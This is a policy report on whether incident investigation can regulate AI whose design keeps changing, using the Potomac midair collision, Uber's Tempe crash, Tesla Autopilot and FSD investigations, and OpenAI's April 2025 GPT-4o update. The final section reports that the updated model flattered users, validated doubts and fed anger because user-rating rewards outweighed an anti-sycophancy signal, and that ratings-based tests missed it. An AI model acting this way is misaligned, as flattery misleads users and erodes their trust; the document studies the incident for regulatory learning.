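# Incident investigation as a way to regulate AI systems whose design keeps changing

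## What incident investigation is, and why changes in AI design might defeat it

Incident investigation means gathering evidence after a harmful event or a near miss to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. Aviation, rail and shipping have relied on it for decades. Researchers and legislators now want to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. A company would have to report when its system contributed to harm, and an investigator would have the power to find out why. Such oversight is incident-based because its duties and corrections follow from events rather than from approval beforehand. The worry is that this may not work for AI, because developers change their designs all the time, while an airliner keeps roughly the same design for decades.

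An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main published definitions and shows that they disagree about whether near misses count as incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts an event only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has actually led, directly or indirectly, to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, also includes alleged harm and "near harm". Two people counting the same year's events under these two definitions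 would reach different totals, and only the one using the database's definition would have near misses to learn from. Laws in the European Union, California and New York define narrower categories.

Reporting an incident means telling an authority, a shared body or the public that it happened, which is separate from investigating it. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued for a mix of mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and reports from citizens and journalists. But a report rarely explains why an incident happened, so CSET also recommended an investigative board for AI, like those in the transport sector.

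### One accident, from notification to follow-up

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was coming in to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The collision happened over the Potomac River, half a mile from the airport, and killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, spent a year on the case.

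Nobody could overlook a collision beside the capital's airport, so the duty to notify matters more for less obvious events, such as near misses. Airliners carry a system that can order the crew to climb or descend away from another aircraft. Operators must tell the NTSB about some of these orders even when everyone lands safely, according to the agency's final report on the accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

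Investigators had the recorders from both aircraft and the tower's audio and radar data, but some evidence about the controllers was lost. Federal rules call for an alcohol test within two hours of a fatal accident, whenever possible, and a drug test within four. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and also employs the controllers, took almost three and a half hours to decide that tests were necessary, and by then the controllers had gone home. It tested them for drugs 18 to 20 hours after the crash and never tested them for alcohol, and the missing evidence cannot be recovered. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress as the board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026) reported no sign that any controller had been drinking, but the NTSB could not definitively exclude it.

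Investigators then reconstructed the events before the collision. About two minutes before it, the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to runway 33, away from the runway that most arrivals were using. The word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's voice recording. Seventeen seconds before the collision, he told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone aboard the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the words "pass behind that". The tower's recording alone would have suggested that the crew ignored an instruction. Investigators had to compare the two recordings to establish that the crew never heard it. They also examined other possible causes and ruled out bad weather, mechanical failure, fatigue and a shortage of staff in the tower.

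A contributing factor is a condition without which an event would have been less likely or less severe, and most accidents have several. The NTSB calls some of these "causal" and uses "contributing" for the rest. *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, an NTSB report, lists first the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. A helicopter at the permitted 200 feet over the river's east bank would have been about 75 feet from a jet descending normally to runway 33. The tower had also come to depend on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, and that night one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. The Army had not made its pilots aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

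There had also been warnings in data that the FAA held but did not routinely aggregate. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The counts come from radar and do not show whether the pilots had each other in sight, so many of the encounters may have been routine.

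The NTSB issued 50 recommendations in its final report, 33 of them to the FAA, but it gave its most pressing advice earlier. On 11 March 2025, 41 days after the crash, it urged the FAA to close the relevant stretch of the helicopter route whenever runway 33 was in use for landings. The FAA had already imposed temporary restrictions, and three days later it removed the stretch from its charts.

The NTSB follows up by grading the replies to its recommendations. In May 2025 it marked that recommendation as closed, because the FAA had done more than it asked, and left open a companion request for an alternative helicopter route. The board can do little more than grade, so a correct recommendation can go unheeded for years before an accident. It listed the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations, including one for a cockpit display of nearby traffic, among the factors that contributed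 to the collision. A collision avoidance system using the same data could have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

### Why the investigator does not regulate

Despite that weakness, the NTSB isn't allowed to issue orders, mostly because that would make it a regulator, and a regulator may turn out to be part of the cause of an accident. The FAA drew the helicopter route and ran the tower, so an FAA inquiry into the Potomac collision would have been an inquiry into itself. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974 for this reason. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's view that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent".

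The NTSB brings the companies and agencies involved into an investigation as "parties", which lets it draw on their expertise for the roughly 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents it investigates each year. Wei and Heim (2026) argue in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that outsiders cooperate more readily with a body that has no regulatory authority, partly because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

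The same reasoning explains why US pilots and controllers who want to report a near miss in confidence write to NASA, the space agency. In 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood air traffic control and crashed into a mountain. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The FAA knew about the near miss but had no way to pass the crew's experience on to other airlines (NASA, 2017). It set out to create a confidential reporting programme, but quickly saw that pilots would not trust one run by the agency that could punish them. It therefore asked NASA, which had no enforcement role, to act as what *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* calls an "honest broker". The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

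Under the founding agreement, which NASA describes in its own newsletter, the FAA funds the programme and provides immunity to people who report, while NASA sets policy and runs the programme. The immunity from enforcement is limited and requires people to report within ten days. NASA may not give the FAA anything that would identify them. NASA's analysts screen the reports for urgent hazards, merge accounts of the same event, remove identifying details, code what remains and put it into a public database.

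Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They also conclude from it that learning from incidents conflicts with holding people to account, because fear of a fine discourages reporting, and that few systems manage both. The Potomac collision shows the limits of even a very good reporting system. ASRS held 33 reports of close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport, going back to 1988. In the latest, from April 2024, a pilot described flying over a helicopter about 300 feet below and asked for better separation along the river, but the route was not moved.

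### Three kinds of AI system

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces text in reply to a prompt; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. The developer usually runs the model on its own servers, though other companies build it into their products and some developers publish models for anyone to download. Using a model leaves a log of prompts and replies for as long as whoever runs the model keeps it. Harm tends to appear first in the life of the user or someone nearby, and the developer may learn of it from a complaint or a newspaper. Automated monitoring helps only in part. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

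An AI agent is a system, usually built on an LLM, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The company or private user who runs it often combines a model from one firm with tools from another and chooses the permissions. The main record of what the agent did is the transcript, which holds the inputs, the actions, the tool outputs and sometimes the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Cockpit recorders capture nothing like the chain of thought, although researchers dispute how faithfully this written reasoning reflects what drives the model. Harm may first appear on somebody else's computer, whose owner has logs of the intrusion or damage but doesn't have the transcript.

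A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data that predicts or proposes proteins, genomes or other biological structures. Its users are typically scientists at universities and companies, who can often download the tool and run it on their own machines, where the developer doesn't see their queries. The tool produces a file, which has no physical effect until someone makes the molecule, so the only record may be some files in one laboratory and an order to a company that synthesises DNA. Any harm would probably appear in a laboratory or a clinic, with nothing about the patient to suggest that a model was involved.

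### The case for starting from what went wrong

Checks before release don't catch every problem. Wei and Heim point out that some LLM abilities are discovered only after release, and that people use general-purpose systems in so many settings that the possible harms are hard to list. Sidhu and colleagues add that checks also miss deliberate attacks and uses that no tester thought of.

Another problem with a rule that applies beforehand is that its drafters must name in advance the property that makes a system worth worrying about. The usual choice has been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining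 Frontier*, explains that this once made sense because developers were improving models chiefly by scaling up pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. That took scarce chips and a great deal of energy, so regulators could watch a handful of rich companies and roughly predict each new model's abilities.

Then developers began to get gains from "reasoning" models, which use more compute when answering. A threshold on training compute does not count that compute, unless lawyers read the Act's wording about cumulative training compute very broadly. Two models on the same side of the threshold can now differ greatly in what they can do. Caputo, writing in early 2025, relied on press reports that gains from pretraining were stalling, which others disputed even then. His point about thresholds holds even if those reports were wrong, because it requires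 only that some gains come from sources other than pretraining.

Under the EU rule, the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, and it must keep the criteria current. Caputo argues, however, that an office with few staff will in practice rely on the computing threshold. A biological design tool, which does one family of tasks, would also probably fall outside a category for general-purpose models, however much computing went into it.

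An incident rule doesn't require regulators to guess in advance which models will be dangerous. A death or a wiped database counts as harm whatever kind of model was involved, and investigators work backwards from there. But an investigation can't start until someone has been hurt, or nearly hurt. An incident rule also doesn't fully avoid thresholds, because a law must still say who has to report. If it picks out those companies by their training compute, it has the same weakness as other compute thresholds.

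### What a change of architecture can break

A system's architecture here means its type of model, its training, and the tools, memory and other models connected to it. Changes in any of these could still undermine an investigation that starts from harm. Four parts of the aviation model look vulnerable.

Changes in AI design can make the categories people use to classify incidents out of date. Sidhu and colleagues describe a taxonomy called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which records what a system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault made it misbehave. They suggest that if people still used a technology-based taxonomy from before the transformer, the 2017 network design on which most LLMs rest, they would now have to classify most incidents as "other". This is an illustration, not a count, but it is plausible. Revising the categories every few years would make figures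 from before and after each revision hard to compare.

Categories based on harm last longer. CSET's harm framework separates tangible from intangible harm and then sorts by kind, such as injury or financial loss. The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Bad medical advice that injures a patient goes in the same category whether it came from a hand-written program or an LLM, but an engineer can't learn from the category what to fix. MIT's other scheme is a middle course. It classifies causes very abstractly, by whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Those distinctions should still apply to any new architecture, though they give little detail about what went wrong. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes, but its editors have not applied any of them to the whole collection.

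The next weak point is evidence. Aircraft carry recorders built for investigators, but AI logs are kept mostly for debugging or billing, and a new design may not produce the same ones. When an agent hands work to five other agents, the record is split among all of them, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems in current agents may not let an investigator trace what happened. A model that reasoned internally instead of in written words would leave no chain of thought to read. Privacy is a reason to keep less evidence, since a complete log of what users typed is itself a hazard. The case of the untested controllers in Washington shows how quickly evidence can be lost for good, even where the rules for keeping it are clear.

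Even when the evidence survives and the cause is clear, the remedy may not last. When the FAA removed a route from a chart, the change also applied to later types of helicopter. But a developer who traces an incident to some part of a model's training may retrain the model, then replace it months later with one trained differently, to which the finding may not apply. How much this matters probably depends on the kind of cause. Sidhu and colleagues outline a scheme by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) for incidents involving agents, which distinguishes factors inside the system, such as training data, from factors in its surroundings, such as the tools it could use, and from errors in its reasoning, such as misreading a request. A finding that the agent had access it did not need should hold for the next model as well, while a finding that the training data rewarded the behaviour may not.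 Many of the Potomac findings concerned workload, data sharing and management, none of which depends much on the design of the aircraft.

Last, an investigator needs to know who should receive its recommendations. The NTSB could send its recommendations to the FAA, the Army and four other named bodies. When an LLM runs on the developer's own servers, the right recipient is usually clear. With an agent, responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the firm that connected the tools, the customer who set the permissions or the user who gave the task, and each of them sees only part of what happened. With a downloaded model, the developer may not know that the user exists. Wei and Heim find a precedent in pesticides, where farm workers, doctors and poison control centres can all report on the same product, and US authorities have built a large network of channels to collect those reports.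 Such channels help authorities find out about harm but do less to settle who must put it right. There may also be more developers to deal with, since Caputo expects more companies to reach the frontier if scale stops being the main barrier.

We therefore have to judge case by case whether the method carries over, by looking at what investigators of AI incidents had to work with and what they could establish from it. The method also has to produce results in time. After the Potomac collision, the dangerous stretch of route was removed from the charts in 44 days, and the full account of causes took almost exactly a year. That is a short time in the life of an airliner, but a leading AI developer may have replaced its best model more than once by then.

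## Self-driving and driver-assistance software: investigations while the software was being replaced

Road vehicles are a good test of whether incident investigation can keep up with changing software. Manufacturers update their cars' software several times a year. US companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and independent investigators have published full accounts for longer.

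The NTSB and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) conduct most of these investigations. The NTSB studies a small number of road crashes in depth. NHTSA sets federal safety standards for vehicles, can demand documents from manufacturers, and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, so unlike the NTSB it is both investigator and regulator.

An automated driving system does all the driving on the roads it was designed for. A driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road the whole time. Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), which Tesla sells to private owners, are both driver-assistance systems, despite their names.

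### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Uber gave investigators the car's data and a playback of what the sensors had picked up. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses both to reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash.

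| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Path it predicted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No change |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and left lane by turns | No change |
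| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Software recognises an emergency but holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

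The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't work out that she was walking steadily across the road. The software also wasn't designed to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross. It could have predicted this from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

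Another design choice delayed the braking before the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or for a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software waited one second before braking, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The software did not alert the operator when that second began. After the delay, it would brake at its permitted maximum only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have softened the impact.

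The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

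The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked up only about a second before the impact. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that controlled the test system, but the tablet's log showed no interaction. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

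The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. Uber had done little to guard against this. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed them but rarely reviewed the video, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Uber had no safety department, and Arizona did not require it to apply for permission to test.

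Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. But Uber's list of earlier crashes would not have revealed the weakness, because in 33 of the 37 incidents since September 2016, another vehicle had run into the test car.

### Which findings outlived the software

The discarded history, the missing assumption about pedestrians and the one-second delay were all specific to that software. Investigators could identify them because the software classified an object, predicted its path and planned a response in separate steps, and logged the result of each. Investigators still depended on Uber for most of this data. But unlike most AI systems, the car also had a second recorder made by another company. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules had separately recorded the car's movements, and the NTSB checked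 that the two records agreed.

Uber had fixed these faults by the time it returned to public roads in December 2018, eleven months before the NTSB published its report. The software now kept an object's history after reclassifying it, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere and no longer suppressed braking. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The NTSB had raised safety problems with Uber during the investigation, but Uber was also running its own reviews, so it's hard to say which prompted each change.

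The report's six recommendations were about managing and overseeing testing, not about code. The NTSB asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. It asked Arizona to require a pre-testing application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review it. It asked the association of state vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary, and to evaluate them.

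All of that would make sense for any driving software, however it was built. Most of it also involves approval or assessment beforehand, so this incident investigation led to a call for the kind of rule that incident-based oversight is supposed to make unnecessary. The report described NHTSA's existing self-assessment process as inadequate, a conclusion NHTSA would have been less likely to reach about itself.

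### Crash reports without miles

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. At first they had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed vehicle. A fall in the number of reports after that date could therefore result from the rule change rather than from improved safety.

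The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles each system drives, so the crash counts can't be used to rank systems by crash rate. Suppose one company's cars have 100 crashes in 100 million miles and another's have 20 in 5 million. The second company's cars crash four times as often per mile, even though they have a fifth as many crashes.

The counts are also uneven, because companies learn about crashes in different ways. Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically, whereas most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customer reports. But even Tesla misses many crashes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla largely receives data only when a crash sets off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla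 had not learned about through its data link.

NHTSA thought that Tesla's better data did not fully explain why its pattern of reports differed from other companies'. Still, it did not rely on a simple comparison of counts, and also examined how individual crashes unfolded, such as how long the hazard had been visible. Adjusting the counts for mileage would help, but a fair comparison would also have to account for road type, since drivers tend to use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

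### Autopilot and a recall by software update

NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021, after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier incidents. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and has cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, including 510 it had gathered through the Standing General Order. It set aside 489, some because the other driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use, and 131 because it couldn't reach a conclusion. The 489 also included 75 crashes involving FSD Beta, an earlier version of FSD.

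That left 467 crashes, 13 of which killed a total of 14 people. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 111, the driver accidentally turned off the automatic steering and the car left the road. In the other 145, the car left the road on a wet or slippery surface (NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024)).

NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the head-on cases to measure how long the hazard had been in view. In 59 of them, it was visible for at least five seconds. Many of these drivers had met Tesla's test for paying attention, which was evidently too easy to pass at the time. NHTSA found crashes in which drivers took evasive action late or not at all across every version of Tesla's hardware. It concluded that people trusted Autopilot because it did so much of the driving, while the checks on their attention were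 weak.

After two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected vehicles on 12 December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began. The remedy was a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The update enlarged the warnings, increased checks on the driver just after Autopilot came on, and suspended drivers from Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignored warnings. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

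It is less clear whether the update worked. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day to assess the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, in the same three categories as before. NHTSA's test centre covered the camera that watches the driver and could find no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings started. Owners of existing cars had to switch on one part of the remedy themselves, and they could switch it off again, even while driving.

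Tesla had also kept changing the software, adjusting the sensitivity of one part of the remedy and releasing separate updates to reduce skidding crashes and high-speed collisions in turning lanes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) asks why Tesla left those updates out of the recall. The omission matters because a recall puts a defect and its remedy on the public record, while an ordinary update may look like routine improvement.

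Even an effective remedy would leave some crashes, so twenty crashes don't prove that this one failed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which the Standing General Order does not collect. The agency does not appear to have announced a result by late 2026.

A smaller case went more smoothly. In early 2025 NHTSA began investigating a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. Tesla released six software updates during the investigation, Electrek reported, including some to help the car detect when snow was blocking a camera. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 after finding about 100 crashes, most with minor damage and none with injuries (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026)).

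But software remedies at other companies can also fall short. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, issued one in November 2025 after its cars broke the rules around school buses. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles, and said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed it, according to a news item alongside CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*.

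### Full Self-Driving after the hand-written rules

FSD changed more fundamentally than Autopilot did during its investigation. In early 2024 Tesla released version 12, and wrote in the release notes that a single neural network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. Engineers call such a network "end-to-end" because it takes in camera images and produces driving commands without hand-written stages in between. It need not contain a step that classifies an object as a bicycle and then applies a rule about bicycles. A developer can also train the network to label objects, but those labels may not determine how the car drives.

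NHTSA opened a new investigation in October 2024 after learning, through the Standing General Order, of four crashes in conditions such as sun glare or fog. The investigation covered both FSD Beta and its replacement, FSD (Supervised). In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall, and extended it to 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026)). By then the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and was examining six more. NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in July (*Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026)), and the investigation was still open in September.

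In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into FSD breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. It covered 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua report in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The investigation was probably still open in March 2026, when Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* counted three simultaneous investigations of FSD.

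In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Its driver-assistance system was reportedly in use, and NHTSA sent a special crash investigation team, as it has for nearly 50 Tesla crashes since 2016 (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). In October NHTSA was reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000, speed in school zones, but it had not yet decided whether to investigate (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).

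Tesla's switch to a neural network didn't prevent any of these cases from starting. The reporting duty depends on whether the system was in use shortly before a crash, not on how the system works. To use its recall power, NHTSA has to show an unreasonable risk to safety, but it doesn't have to find the line of code responsible.

NHTSA could even narrow down the visibility problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). In 2024 it loosely described the defect as a failure of "system engineering controls" to react to poor visibility. By 2026 it was focusing on the part of FSD that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA could describe what that part was meant to do and test whether it worked, without knowing how the network determined steering.

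Investigators' findings about inattentive drivers have also lasted. Before it reported on the Tempe crash, the NTSB had already listed overreliance on automation among the causes of two others, in Florida in 2016 and in California in January 2018. NHTSA found the same problem with Autopilot. In September 2026 a US congressman, Raja Krishnamoorthi, urged the transport secretary to act after NBC News found dozens of videos of drivers who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas. Some owners use a folded banknote to cover the camera that watches them, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*. Videos can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, but the weakness, a driver who stops paying attention, is much the same as in Uber's test car eight years earlier.

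Tracing a crash to a specific rule is much harder now. In Tempe, investigators could point to the rule that discarded the woman's history, and Uber could rewrite it. When an end-to-end network runs a red light, there may be no such rule, and the developer's main remedy is to retrain the network and check whether it behaves better. This can still produce useful evidence. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that Tesla's analysis suggested a later update to the visibility check might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. But this is Tesla's own estimate, and it leaves the other six crashes unexplained.

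Uber also ran its own simulation, but the NTSB could compare the result with a stated design change. When a network has been retrained, an investigator has to judge the change mostly by how often the fault recurs, which requires mileage figures that NHTSA does not collect under its reporting order.

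## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025: an incident in a language model

ChatGPT poses the same difficulty as a retrained driving network, because its behaviour also comes from training rather than written rules. But its failures usually leave no physical damage that would prompt an investigation.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, an LLM used in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger, encouraged them to act on impulse and deepened their bad moods. "Sycophancy" is the usual name for a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

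OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, but users noticed. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday it published a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which thanked the people who had spoken up.

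The rollback was extremely fast compared with changing a helicopter route or recalling a car. OpenAI still had the old version and could restore it without knowing what was wrong with the new one.

### How OpenAI explained the change

In its first explanation, OpenAI said little more than that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called this "relatively thin". He was much happier with the longer account that followed on 2 May, which reminded him of a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails (Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*).

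The longer account begins with how OpenAI updates a model. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

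The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

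Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can reply honestly or flatter him. The primary signal scores the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.4, while the user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9, respectively.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
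| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Training favours honesty with the first set of weights and flattery with the second, although both signals score responses exactly as they did before.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish the real weights or say what the primary signal measured. It could have tested the explanation by retraining the model without the user ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared, but it reported no such experiment. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The account is plausible and more candid than it had to be, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

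### Why the checks missed it

Before a release, OpenAI tested the model "offline" with fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and on personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm well-meaning users too.

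OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. Those with the new version seemed to like it. But the test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained to win approval would tend to get good ratings whether or not it had become more useful, so the test was a weak check for flattery.

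The remaining check was the people whose job was to talk to the model before release, and some of them told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI relied on its good figures over this vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The FAA had made similarly little use of its own data before the Potomac collision.

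### What OpenAI promised

In its two accounts, OpenAI made these main commitments:

- to treat problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- to give more weight to testers' impressions;
- to add tests for sycophancy and improve its offline tests and user trials;
- to measure better whether models follow the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave;
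- to let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase;
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- to give far more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback;
- to let users choose among several default personalities.

OpenAI rolled back the update and said on 2 May that it was already adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It is hard to establish how far it kept its other promises. Anyone can see whether OpenAI announces an update or offers a menu of personalities. But its most important promise was to hold back a model when testers are uneasy, and the public doesn't normally hear about releases that are held back. No outside body grades OpenAI's progress as the NTSB grades replies to its recommendations.

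### An event with no time or place

The Tempe crash happened at one spot, and investigators could divide its last six seconds into steps. The GPT-4o update affected conversations all over the world for several days. Normally, only the user and OpenAI would have a record of each conversation, and both have good reasons to keep it private.

The cause was also of a different kind. An LLM may answer the same question well one time and badly the next, and versions of GPT-4o before the update presumably flattered people too. An investigator examining one bad reply can say that the update made such replies more likely, but usually can't say that this reply would have been better without it. Doctors face the same problem in explaining why a particular smoker developed lung cancer.

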